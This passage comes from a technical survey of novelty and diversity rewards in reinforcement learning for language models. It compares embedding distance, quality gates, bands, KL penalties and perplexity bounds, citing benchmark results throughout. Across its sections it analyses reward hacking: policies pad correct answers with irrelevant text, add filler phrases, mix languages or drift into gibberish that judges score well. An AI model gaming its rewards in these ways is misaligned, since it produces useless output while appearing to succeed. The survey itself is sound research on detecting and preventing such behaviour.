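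By this estimate, even text unrelated to the prompt could be worth adding. Related text keeps more of the similarity to the prompt but adds less distance. If responses below a minimum similarity got no diversity reward, the question about powers of five would be more likely to fail than the dog problem, which might still pass.

### A reward model for the whole response

Chen and colleagues stopped the padding by replacing the outcome reward with a reward model that scores the entire response. On GSM8K, 76.3% of single answers were correct with the diversity term and 76.8% without it. At least one of ten answers was correct for 91.2% of problems with the term and 87.9% without it, so the responses still differed in useful ways.

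The remedy gives up the main advantage of mathematics as a training task, which is that a program can check the answer quickly and exactly. A reward model is an additional network to run, and it can score a well-written solution with an arithmetic mistake above a clumsy correct one. The researchers list the dependence on a reward model as a limitation, since most training for reasoning uses outcome rewards. They give no accuracy for an outcome reward without the diversity term, so the loss of accuracy is unknown. The diversity calculation takes almost no time. A training step took 36.2 seconds with it and 36.8 without it.

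A reward model also has to penalise the kind of padding that a policy learns to produce. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method in which a model answers each prompt in six numbered roles. Each answer earns a reward for its distance from the nearest of the other five, if a reward model scores it highly enough. One model trained this way, GLM-4-9B, learned to begin with needless phrases such as "As a model...", which the reward model did not penalise. When the researchers removed these openings, the model's quality score on NoveltyBench rose from 2.74 to 3.30. They attribute the habit to the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher.

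### Embeddings compared with other novelty signals

Despite these problems, embedding distance may still be a better signal than the alternatives. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared three signals under otherwise equal conditions in *ExTra*. Their novelty reward goes only to correct answers. In its standard form, it is one minus the answer's highest cosine similarity to any other correct answer in the response group or to any of the six most recent correct answers to the same prompt. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. All runs used a technique that restarts failed attempts from a promising partial solution.

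| Novelty signal | One answer correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Surprisal under the policy | 49.4% | 67.9% |
| New 4-grams | 51.0% | 68.2% |
| Embedding distance | 52.0% | 73.2% |

Embeddings were one point better than 4-grams on single answers but five points better on 16 attempts. Hu, Jia and colleagues suggest that a 4-gram reward produces paraphrases of the same solution, which would not help with problems that need a different method. The comparison does not include the spread over repeated runs, so the one-point difference could be noise. The five-point difference is less likely to be noise, since solving one more problem on either of the smallest benchmarks raises the average by only 0.6 points. Embeddings added about 200 seconds to each training step, compared with 37 for 4-grams.

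These scores measure accuracy, so they do not show whether the correct answers contained irrelevant text. By default, the encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, ignores everything after roughly the first 256 tokens, while answers in this experiment could run to 4,096. If the researchers kept the default, the reward compared only the openings of long solutions, and irrelevant text added at the end earned no reward. Chen and colleagues used the same encoder but limited GSM8K answers to 256 tokens, so the added problems could affect their embeddings.

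Plain distance did less well in a second comparison. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) also rewards novelty only in correct answers from Qwen3-1.7B, but it trains separate models to explore and calculates two of its signals from a model's internal representations of each solution. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 45.6% without a novelty reward and 47.3% with four times as many training steps. Cosine distance to the 16 nearest earlier solutions gave 47.4%, about the same as longer training. Random network distillation gave 48.9%, and a measure called the elliptical bonus gave 48.1%.

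The elliptical bonus for a vector u of length 1 is

b(u) = √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u), with Σ = I + Σⱼ uⱼuⱼᵀ

where the sum runs over the earlier solutions. If all n earlier solutions have the same vector as the new one, b is 1/√(n + 1), so the measure extends the old count-based bonus to texts that are similar but not identical. It is also closely related to DQO. Each answer's share in DQO equals log(1 + b²), with b calculated from the other answers in the group. Neither formula includes the prompt.

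### Checking parts of a response

Irrelevant text after an answer would earn no reward if the encoder received only the text up to the answer. Cutting the text there is easy in GSM8K, because four hash signs mark where the answer begins. Chen and colleagues do not report trying this.

In the nearest experiment, *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), correct solutions were rewarded for differing in wording or formulas. Hu, Zhang and colleagues compared calculating diversity from the complete response with calculating it from only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens. Using the shorter sections lowered both accuracy and entropy. But a fixed limit can cut off part of the solution, so the result is only weak evidence against measuring diversity up to the answer and ignoring the text after it.

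Stopping at the answer doesn't exclude irrelevant text that a model could put before it. For models that write their reasoning separately, *Forty Shades of Blue* avoids this problem by removing the reasoning and embedding only the final answer. Digressions within that answer still count towards its distance from the other answers.

Another possibility is to divide the response into parts and compare each with the prompt. The relevance score could be the lowest of these similarities:

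relevance(y) = minⱼ cos(φ(x), φ(partⱼ))

A correct solution at the beginning could then no longer make up for a new problem at the end. None of the methods discussed here uses such a score as a reward. One difficulty is that a threshold high enough to exclude the story about the dog could also exclude necessary calculations. The line "300/60 = 5" is a necessary step in Bobby's problem, but it has less in common with a question about lunch breaks than the story does.

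*Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) embeds separate parts of a response and compares them with each other to check whether a diversity reward based on counting marked changes of approach reflects real changes. The embedding score correlated with the reward at 0.57, and the text before and after a marked change differed more than the text around random points. Switching to a different problem would probably also produce a large difference, so this comparison cannot distinguish that from a change of method.

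A relevance check can test whether text is consistent with the task instead of measuring its similarity to the prompt. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite examples for another model's training, first tests whether each rewrite is still consistent with the original task. It then calculates embedding diversity only among the rewrites that pass. If fewer than two pass, the diversity reward is zero. An invalid rewrite therefore gets no diversity reward and does not distort the scores of the valid ones. This protection depends on the test, because irrelevant text in a rewrite that passes can still increase its distance from the others.

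The most direct check is to ask another language model whether every part of the response helps to answer the prompt. A capable judge should recognise that Bobby's dog has nothing to do with the office breaks. Hu, Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as a judge, but only after training. It ranked solutions from several models for completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, and placed those from their method first in 76.4% of cases. The ranking combines four criteria, so it does not measure relevance separately. It was also never part of the reward, so training did not reward the policy for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Baldo and colleagues did include a judge's decisions in the reward, through automatically generated penalties, but they did not combine them with a competing novelty reward.

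Open-ended prompts need a looser definition of relevance. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model in *Forty Shades of Blue* gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Scoring answers by their similarity to the prompt would probably favour an answer that repeats the question over one that just names a colour. It could also fail to catch answers that stay on the subject but fit the request less well. When the prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model's six roles named six different books, including *The Great Gatsby* and *The Night Fire*, a Michael Connelly crime novel that is a much less obvious choice for such lists.

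## Paying for novelty only in good answers

Gibberish filters and relevance checks each detect one kind of fault. A broader defence ties the novelty reward to an overall measure of quality, such as a reward model's score or the correctness of the final answer, so that useless text gets little reward however unusual it is. How well this works depends on the formula that combines novelty and quality and on how often the quality measure is wrong.

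### Five formulas

Let q be an answer's quality and d its novelty. Researchers have combined them in five ways:

- A weighted sum gives q + w·d, where w is the weight of novelty.
- A product gives q·d.
- A gate gives q + w·d if q reaches a threshold τ, and only q otherwise.
- A cap gives q + min(w·d, c), so novelty never adds more than c.
- Separate bands give every good answer a reward from a high range and every bad answer one from a low range. Novelty only decides the position within the range.

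The table below compares these on the four answers about a rainy afternoon. The novelty scores are the cosine distances from the earlier example, and the quality scores are invented. The weight is 3, the threshold is 0.5 and the cap is 0.6. The bands run from 0.5 to 1 and from −1 to −0.5, with the more novel answer at the top of each.

| Answer | Quality | Novelty | Sum | Product | Gate | Cap | Bands |
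|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Unusual but good | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Fluent but off-topic | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Random tokens | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

With the sum, the random tokens outscore both good answers. The group's average score is 2.08, so the update would make both good answers less probable and both useless ones more probable. A smaller weight avoids this. The random tokens outscore the ordinary answer only at weights above 1.14, and the unusual one only at weights above 2.

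Multiplying quality by novelty gives the random tokens a score of zero, because their quality is zero. But the sentence about the treaty still scores slightly higher than the ordinary answer, because it has nine times the novelty and one-eighth the quality. Multiplying also favours repetition when quality scores are negative. A bad answer with a quality of −2 and a novelty of 0.8 scores −1.6, while an equally bad answer that nearly copies another, with a novelty of 0.1, scores −0.2.

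The gate, the cap and the bands all keep both good answers ahead of the bad ones. Under the gate, a bad answer gains nothing from novelty, but with a cap or bands, the more novel of two bad answers can still get the higher reward. Training may then favour nonsense when every answer in a group is bad. The capped surprisal bonus described earlier had this weakness.

### A safe weight for a sum

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, proved that a weighted sum is safe if the weight is small enough. Their simplified objective for a policy π is

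J(π) = E[r(y)] + λ·E[d(y, y′)]

where y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy, r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and d is the distance between the two. If D is the largest possible distance, the best policy never gives a wrong answer as long as

λ < 1/(2D)

The proof works by moving a little probability from a wrong answer to a correct one. For each unit of probability moved, the first term rises by 1 and the second falls by at most 2λD. The 2 is there because the answer can be either member of the pair. If 2λD is less than 1, the move raises the total, so a policy that gives wrong answers cannot be the best. If distances are between 0 and 1, any weight λ below 0.5 meets this condition.

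The proof also shows why novelty is worth adding. If only correctness is rewarded, a policy that always uses one method gets the same reward as a policy that uses several. If different methods lie further apart than two versions of the same method, even a tiny λ makes the best policy use all of them.

The result describes the best possible policy, not the training that leads to it. When every answer in a group is wrong, the most unusual one still gets the highest reward, however small the weight on novelty.

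### The product in DARLING

Li and colleagues multiplied the quality and diversity scores in DARLING because the two are on different scales, so one could dominate a plain sum. They also tested adding the scores after standardising each one (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation). In these runs, an answer's novelty was the share of other answers in its group that the learned classifier labelled as different in meaning.

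| Reward in training | AlpacaEval wins | Arena-Hard wins (creative writing) | Arena-Hard wins (hard prompts) | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 2.08 |
| Quality + novelty | 53.2% | 69.2% | 32.7% | 5.23 |
| Quality × novelty | 55.2% | 68.8% | 31.1% | 5.49 |

The product scored two points higher than the sum on AlpacaEval, and the differences between them on Arena-Hard are within the margin of error. The first row somewhat understates how well training for quality alone performs.

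The sum did not collapse here, and two features of the experiment probably helped. Standardising kept the novelty term from growing much larger than the quality term. The measure of meaning also capped novelty at 1, which a good answer can reach by meaning something different from all the others, so nonsense could not score higher. With embedding distance, nonsense can score higher, because good answers to the same prompt stay fairly close together and nonsense can be further away.

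*Forty Shades of Blue* reports a less favourable result for the product. Training Qwen3-8B with DARLING's method on the paper's own mixture of prompts lowered its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks from 62.9% to 57.9%. Training on the kind of prompts Li and colleagues had used left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.7%. On PreScience, where a model proposes a research paper that could follow from earlier ones, the model trained on the mixture gave much more varied proposals, but their quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33 out of 10. That score measures similarity to the paper scientists actually wrote next, so varied proposals would tend to lose points even if they were sensible, but the loss of accuracy on the general benchmarks is harder to attribute to the scoring.

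### Novelty rewards for correct answers only

When a program can check the final answer, correctness can serve as the gate. Hu, Zhang and colleagues combine such a gate with a cap in their method, DIVER:

r + λ·min(d, σ) if the answer is correct, and r otherwise

Here r is the outcome reward, σ is the cap, and the weight λ falls during training so that exploration happens mostly early. Novelty was measured in two ways: as the average of 1 − BLEU between an answer and the others in its group, and as the share of an answer's formulas that occur in no other answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 42.3% with the first measure and 43.0% with the second, compared with 40.7% for similar training without a novelty reward.

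To test the correctness condition, the researchers also tried giving the bonus to all answers and giving it only to wrong ones. In both cases, accuracy on the test problems dropped severely. The answers also became far longer, since a long answer has more room for phrases and formulas that no other answer contains. A length penalty stopped most of the growth but did not restore accuracy, so the model evidently had ways to get the bonus other than padding.

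Hu, Zhang and colleagues also present a proof that their bonus cannot change which policy is best. It relies on potential-based shaping, a standard technique that spreads a bonus over the steps of an episode. Each new token earns the discounted change in diversity, γd(sₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ). When these rewards are summed over the answer, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

γᵀ·d(complete answer) − d(prompt)

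Shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if this total is the same for every answer, which designers usually ensure by setting d to zero at the end of the episode. In DIVER, d is zero for the prompt but not for the complete answer, so the total is an ordinary novelty bonus. Without further limits, a wrong answer with enough diversity could outscore a correct one. The collapse in the ablation fits this reading and suggests that the correctness condition, rather than shaping, is what prevents this.

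A cap on the bonus has little effect when every answer in a group is correct. Their rewards then differ only in the bonus, and DIVER adds it before GRPO standardises the rewards, which enlarges small differences. Four correct answers with bonuses of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then makes the first two less probable because of trivial differences in wording.

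Hu, Jia and colleagues avoid this in ExTra by adding the novelty reward after GRPO has standardised the outcome reward. With a weight of 1, the same four answers all get positive advantages, from 0.10 to 0.13. However, the weight now directly controls the size of the update. The table gives their averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Weight of novelty | One answer correct | At least one of 16 correct |
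|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

With the novelty reward at a weight of 5, both scores were lower than without it, even though only correct answers could receive it. In a group with three correct answers out of six, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 for being correct. At this weight, a novelty of 0.4 adds 2 more, so the most unusual correct answers dominate the update. Some of these answers may contain faulty reasoning that led to the right result, which a check of the final answer cannot detect.

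A correctness gate also gives up part of the original purpose of an exploration bonus, which was to help an agent that had not yet found any reward. If the model always gets a problem wrong, it never earns the bonus on that problem. For such problems, ExTra relies on restarts from partial solutions.

### Separate bands for common and uncommon answers

Zhou and colleagues use bands in EVOL-RL, a method for training on problems without an answer key. The model samples 64 answers to each problem, and the most common final answer serves as the standard. Each answer then gets

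- 0.5 + βũ if it agrees with the most common answer
- −1 + βũ if it gives a different number
- −1 if it gives no number in the required format

The novelty ũ comes from embeddings of the reasoning. It combines an answer's average similarity to others in the same band with its highest similarity to any answer in the group. Rescaling within each band then gives the least novel answer 0 and the most novel 1. With the default β of 0.5, the bands run from 0.5 to 1 and from −1 to −0.5.

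The researchers varied β while training Qwen3-4B-Base on 500 competition problems. These are averages over the four benchmarks they report:

| β | High band | Low band | One answer correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | −1 to −0.5 | 38.4% | 67.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1 to 0 | 36.7% | 61.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 2 | −1 to 0.5 | 26.5% | 56.1% |
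| 2.0 | 0.5 to 2.5 | −1 to 1 | 19.5% | 52.0% |

The bands meet at 1.5, and accuracy had collapsed by then. But the results were already worse at 1.0, where every answer in the high band still beats every answer in the low one. The reason may be that GRPO compares each answer with the group's average. If novelty is spread evenly within both bands and a share p of the answers is in the high band, the average reward is

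1.5p − 1 + β/2

The most novel answer in the low band gets −1 + β. This is above this average whenever p is less than β/3, so training makes that answer more probable. At the default β, this happens only if fewer than a sixth of the answers agree with the most common one. The limit is a third when β is 1.0 and half when β is 1.5. On hard problems, where answers scatter widely, training can therefore reinforce an answer merely for being strange, even if the bands are well separated. For example, it could reinforce incoherent reasoning that ends in a number in the right format.

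At the default setting, the extra variety seems to have been genuine. In a separate run on 30 AIME problems, a larger language model compared pairs of correct solutions and judged whether they used different mathematical approaches. It judged that 11.1% of pairs did before training and 22.2% did afterwards. The comparison covered at most 51 pairs, so the exact figures are unreliable.

### MoDA's adaptive gate

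Open-ended prompts have no correct answer to serve as a gate, and a fixed threshold on a reward model's score would be too easy for some prompts and impossible for others. MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, sets a separate threshold for each prompt. Before training, the original model answers the prompt five times and a reward model scores the answers. The threshold is

τ = s_min + α(s_max − s_mean)

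where s_min, s_max and s_mean are the lowest, highest and average of the five scores, and α is a constant. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. An answer can thus pass the gate while scoring well below the original model's average of 5.

During training, the answer from each of the six roles gets

quality reward + 100 · gate · distance + penalties

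The gate is 1 if the answer's score s reaches the threshold τ and 0 if not. The quality reward is μ·tanh((s − τ)/σ), where μ sets its maximum and σ depends on the spread of the original scores. It is positive above the threshold, negative below it, and levels off at both ends. Even if no answer passes, the quality reward is higher for better answers, so the model can still learn.

The distance is half the cosine distance to the nearest other answer, so two copies of the same answer both get zero. The two pairs of duplicates that outscored four different answers on average distance would therefore also get zero. The formula ignores the prompt, so only the gate keeps the model from getting the large reward for changing the subject.

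The weight of 100 makes quality almost irrelevant once an answer has passed. If μ is 1, an answer just above the threshold can gain at most 1 by improving in quality, and it gains the same amount by lowering its similarity to its nearest neighbour by 0.02. MoDA in effect trains the model to be as varied as possible while staying above the threshold.

Three penalties target tricks that a reward model might miss: answers longer than 512 tokens, answers in the wrong language, and answers with faulty formatting or mentions of the role number. Without the language penalty, answers mixed languages again in some cases and quality fell, though the paper gives no figures. Only answers that pass the gate earn the distance reward, so the reward model must have accepted many of these mixed-language answers. GLM-4-9B mixed languages so badly that the researchers had to make the penalty at least a hundred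 times stronger.

### Training without the gate

The ablations compare MoDA with simpler rewards on Qwen3-8B. The researchers measured accuracy on seven general benchmarks, with and without the role instructions, and the average cosine distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

| Reward in training | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
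| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.13 |
| Novelty only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.99 |
| Sum, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.20 |
| Sum, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.98 |
| Sum, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.97 |
| MoDA, weight 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.26 |

When the reward was novelty alone, or a sum with a weight of 10 or more, accuracy with roles fell to between 5% and 11%. Five of the seven benchmarks offer a fixed choice of answers, so guessing would average around 20%. The lower scores mean that the models mostly gave no usable answer. Their answers to open-ended prompts were almost at right angles in embedding space, as unrelated texts would be.

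The damage was largely confined to prompts with a role instruction. Without one, all the models still scored above 60%. A useful side effect of tying diversity to an explicit instruction is that a user who wants one reliable answer can leave the instruction out.

The sum with a weight of 1 improved accuracy, in line with the proof that small weights are safe. Weights of 10 and 100 gave nearly identical results, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any further increase in the weight once novelty dominates. The same division helps explain why MoDA can use a weight of 100 while ExTra, which adds its bonus after the division, does badly at 5.

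MoDA's distance of 0.26 is small compared with the collapsed models' distances. In the paper's main results, MoDA's distance is 0.48 on the same kind of prompts, probably because that model trained for twice as long.

### Quality behind the gate

If the gate works, answers should become more varied without getting worse. In the paper's NoveltyBench results, averaged over three random seeds, this happened for only two of the four models. The quality score comes from a reward model not used in training.

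| Model | Distance before | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking disabled | 0.22 | 0.47 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking enabled | 0.26 | 0.80 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.39 | 4.80 | 6.17 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 4.14 | 2.70 |

The second row is the most worrying. When Qwen3-8B could reason before answering, the distance between its answers tripled and their quality fell by 31%. The standard errors are about 0.05, so this is not sampling noise. NoveltyBench gives credit for several distinct good answers, so the extra variety should have raised the score if each answer had stayed as good. An average distance of 0.80 is also high for answers to the same question.

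The answers behind these numbers were not necessarily nonsense. A reward model may give a low score to an uncommon answer that a person would accept, and needless opening phrases accounted for part of GLM-4-9B's loss, as described earlier. On HypoBench, where models propose explanations for patterns in data, the thinking model's distance rose even more, from 0.16 to 0.88, but its quality fell only from 3.93 to 3.71 out of 5. The paper does not explain why thinking made such a difference on NoveltyBench. Whatever the reason, passing the gate in training did not guarantee the original level of quality on new prompts.

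The paper's main comparison cannot settle the matter. It plots diversity on Infinite-Chat, a collection of open-ended questions, against accuracy on the seven general benchmarks, and MoDA scores higher on both. The researchers used benchmark accuracy, measured without roles, because Infinite-Chat has no quality score of its own. The thinking model's distance on Infinite-Chat rose from 0.14 to 0.91, close to that of the collapsed models, and the chart doesn't show whether those answers were good.

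The printed examples are mixed. When asked to name one cocktail made with rum, the original Qwen3-8B suggested a margarita, which is made with tequila, three times out of six. After training, all six roles gave a drink with rum in it. One was a mojito, but most of the others appear to be inventions, such as the "Midnight Mallard", with a glowing neon feather as an optional garnish. Another role wrote its recipe in the voice of "The Archivist of Oasis Prime". When asked for a random chess move in reply to White's opening move, one role gave a second move for White, which differed from the other answers but did not answer the question.

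### When the judge is wrong

A gate can exclude only what its judge detects as bad. A program that checks only the final answer does not check the rest of the text, so irrelevant text after a correct solution received novelty rewards in the experiments described earlier.

EVOL-RL judges answers by majority vote, so it gives correct answers negative rewards when the majority is wrong. During one run, about half of the problems with a wrong majority answer also had at least one correct minority answer. The novelty term reduces the penalty for unusual minority answers, which seems to help preserve correct ones. After 105 training steps, 55.5% of the problems with a wrong majority still had a correct minority answer, compared with 38.3% for a similar method that rewards only agreement with the majority. EVOL-RL also uses an entropy bonus and a change to the update rule, so the novelty term may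 not explain the whole difference.

Reward models evaluate the whole answer, but they have biases. MoDA's reward model favors longer answers, and Baldo and colleagues found a bias toward dialogue that sounds profound but is contradictory. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that leading reward models, including one from the family that MoDA uses, can score some gibberish above good answers, although they give plain random text low scores.

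Training can favor nonsense even when the judge's average error rate is low. Suppose a judge passes every good answer and only 5% of nonsense, and that novelty is 0.4 for a good answer and 0.8 for nonsense. Nonsense then earns an average novelty reward of 0.04, a tenth of what a good answer earns. But if the judge always passes one particular kind of nonsense, that kind earns 0.8 every time, and training can make it common.

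Raising the threshold helps only if the judge ranks nonsense below good answers. If it scores some kind of nonsense as excellent writing, a higher threshold will exclude genuine but ordinary answers first. Scoring the finished model with a different judge, as NoveltyBench did for MoDA, can at least expose the problem. That check was not fully independent, because both reward models belong to the Skywork series and may make some of the same errors.

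## KL penalties and perplexity bounds

A reward model or answer checker can be wrong about nonsense, so it helps to also limit how far a model's text may depart from what a reference model would write. Random tokens are extremely improbable under any good language model, so this limit should stop them even when the reward model or checker does not. A KL penalty discourages such departures during training, while a perplexity bound limits how improbable each answer can be under the reference model.

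### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a fixed prompt, let R(y) be the total reward for answer y, including any novelty reward. With reference model π₀, training with a KL penalty maximises

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the sums run over all possible answers and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple formula, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a term λ(Σπ(y) − 1) and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

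R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The best policy is therefore

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. Each answer starts with its probability under the reference model, and training multiplies that probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

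### When noise wins

Suppose the reference model gives all worthless text together a probability of one in a million, and a novelty reward gives this text a total reward 1 higher than that of useful text. After training, the odds of worthless text against useful text are about

10⁻⁶ · exp(1/β)

| β | Odds of worthless text | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00015 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2% |
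| 0.072 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 485 | 99.8% |

The crossover is at β = 1/ln(10⁶), or about 0.072. Halving the penalty from β = 0.108 to 0.054 raises the share of worthless text from 1% to 99%. The change is abrupt because β is in the denominator of an exponent.

A larger reward has the same effect as a smaller β, since only their ratio matters. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1, worthless text needs a reward advantage of 1.38 to dominate, and at 0.01 it needs only 0.14. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can enlarge small reward differences, so a β that looks safe next to the raw rewards may be too small.

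*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so does the best policy, and concludes that the best policy cannot collapse. But a nonzero probability can be tiny. At β = 0.01, the odds against useful text in the example are about 10³⁷ to 1.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran long enough, but real training usually stops earlier. A model that samples eight answers per prompt would need about 125,000 prompts to produce one-in-a-million text once, and it cannot learn from the reward for such text until it samples some. It is more likely to get there gradually, through answers with one or two odd tokens, which are much more common and may already earn slightly more novelty reward.

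### Rewards that grow without limit

A reward for total surprisal under the reference model cancels the KL penalty directly. If the novelty reward is −w·log π₀(y) and nothing else affects the reward, the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 − w/β)

At w = β the exponent is zero, so all texts are equally likely whatever the reference model. If w is larger than β, the texts least probable under the reference model become the most common. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) states that the formula for the best policy holds only if the average of exp(R/β) under the reference model is finite. A surprisal reward with w ≥ β violates this condition when text length is unlimited.

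*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for errors in a reward model. If large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), a KL penalty can work well. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. This is because moving a small probability q to a text with reference probability p adds roughly q·log(q/p) to the KL divergence, but adds q times the text's reward to the expected reward. If the reward grows faster than log(1/p) as p shrinks, the gain exceeds the penalty for rare enough texts, however small q is.

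Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. Novelty rewards based on cosine distance or the share of new n-grams have a maximum, so they also avoid this problem, but they don't avoid the crossover.

### Training without the penalty

Several current methods for training reasoning models have no KL penalty. The most influential is probably DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that removed it. *FIPO* (2026) and *ARMOR* (2026) both use DAPO as their main baseline, although *ARMOR* calls the KL penalty the standard defence against over-optimisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the policy and reference model together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs.

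With an outcome reward alone, this may do little harm, because gibberish rarely ends in a correct answer. It may do more harm with a novelty reward, because without a penalty β is effectively zero and the formula above puts all probability on the highest-scoring text, however improbable it was at the start. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same limit for correctness rewards, where any advantage in correctness eventually outweighs closeness to the original model as β shrinks. The entropy explosion that Jiang and colleagues observed and the remarks after answers in DARLING's mathematics runs both occurred without a KL penalty.

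Training without the KL penalty can also fail when there is no novelty reward. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model, and in the run without the penalty, entropy collapsed and then reward did too. The text-generating software and the training software had also begun to assign increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens. The run with the penalty remained stable. This suggests that the KL penalty stabilises training, but gives little evidence about whether it stops gibberish.

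### An entropy bonus pulls the other way

The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, as this identity shows:

−β·KL = β·H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π₀(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy over whole answers. The last term rewards text that the reference model finds probable. Adding a separate entropy bonus with weight λ strengthens only H(π), and the best policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/(β+λ)) · exp(R(y)/(β+λ))

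The exponent on π₀ is now below 1, which flattens the reference model's preferences.

Hong and colleagues used both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus in their red-teaming experiments and explained why the two conflict. The KL penalty keeps the text natural, but it also ties the policy to a reference model that may be bad at the task. When they raised β, the test prompts became more varied but succeeded less often. They added the entropy bonus because it pulls the policy towards a uniform distribution and lets it move away from the reference model, but text sampled uniformly over tokens is gibberish.

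With their weights (β = 0.001 and λ = 0.01), the exponent is 1/11. A text that is a million times less probable than another under the reference model counts as only 3.5 times less probable in the combined objective. The bonus can also exceed the main reward, which is at most 1. Ten tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 have an entropy of 108 nats, which adds 1.08 if the bonus is computed over whole texts, as in the formula. If these tokens have an average surprisal of 15 nats under the reference model, the KL penalty subtracts only about 0.04.

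Training did not reach that point. Hong and colleagues found that success rates and diversity were similar for entropy weights below 1.0, and that success dropped clearly only at 1.0. In that comparison, they trained only the first two layers of a small model and did not measure whether the prompts were coherent.

Slocum and colleagues weight entropy and closeness to the reference model separately because, they argue, an ordinary KL penalty destroys variety. If 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% another, and the reference model finds both equally likely, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Their method gives entropy the larger weight. When that weight was twice the other, a model with seven billion parameters wrote more varied stories, with much less damage to the text than raising the sampling temperature caused. At a temperature of 1.4, one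 story broke off into fragments of code.

A ratio of 2 shrinks a millionfold difference in probability to a thousandfold one. Hong and colleagues used weights that give a ratio of 11. Slocum and colleagues also report that quality begins to fall at high ratios. They trained on a fixed set of ranked answers, so their model could not be rewarded for nonsense it generated during training.

### Ceilings, penalties and bands

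A perplexity bound limits each answer instead of the policy as a whole. If s(y) is the average surprisal per token under the reference model, there are several ways to set one:

- A hard ceiling withholds the novelty reward from any answer with s(y) above a limit b.
- A soft penalty subtracts an amount that grows with surprisal, such as μ·max(0, s(y) − b).
- A band pays the novelty reward only if a ≤ s(y) ≤ b, which also excludes very predictable text.

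Enough novelty reward can outweigh a soft KL penalty, but a hard ceiling on perplexity excludes any answer above it, however novel. One reason to add a lower limit is that repetitive text is easy to predict, which McCoy and colleagues mention as a flaw in using low perplexity to measure quality. An answer that repeats one new phrase fifty times could easily stay under the ceiling and still differ from every other answer.

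Few if any published systems seem to have combined a novelty reward with a hard ceiling or a band on perplexity. A soft penalty is common, because the KL penalty includes β times the answer's total surprisal under the reference model. Under the cap that Dai and colleagues use, an answer still gets the maximum bonus however high its perplexity is, so the cap is not a hard ceiling on perplexity.

In the rainy-afternoon example, the unusual good answer had an assumed surprisal of 5 bits per token, the sentence about the treaty had 6 and the random tokens had 17.2. A ceiling between 6 and 17 bits would exclude the random tokens but admit both the good answer and the treaty sentence. Excluding the treaty sentence as well would require a ceiling between 5 and 6 bits, which would probably reject other good answers.

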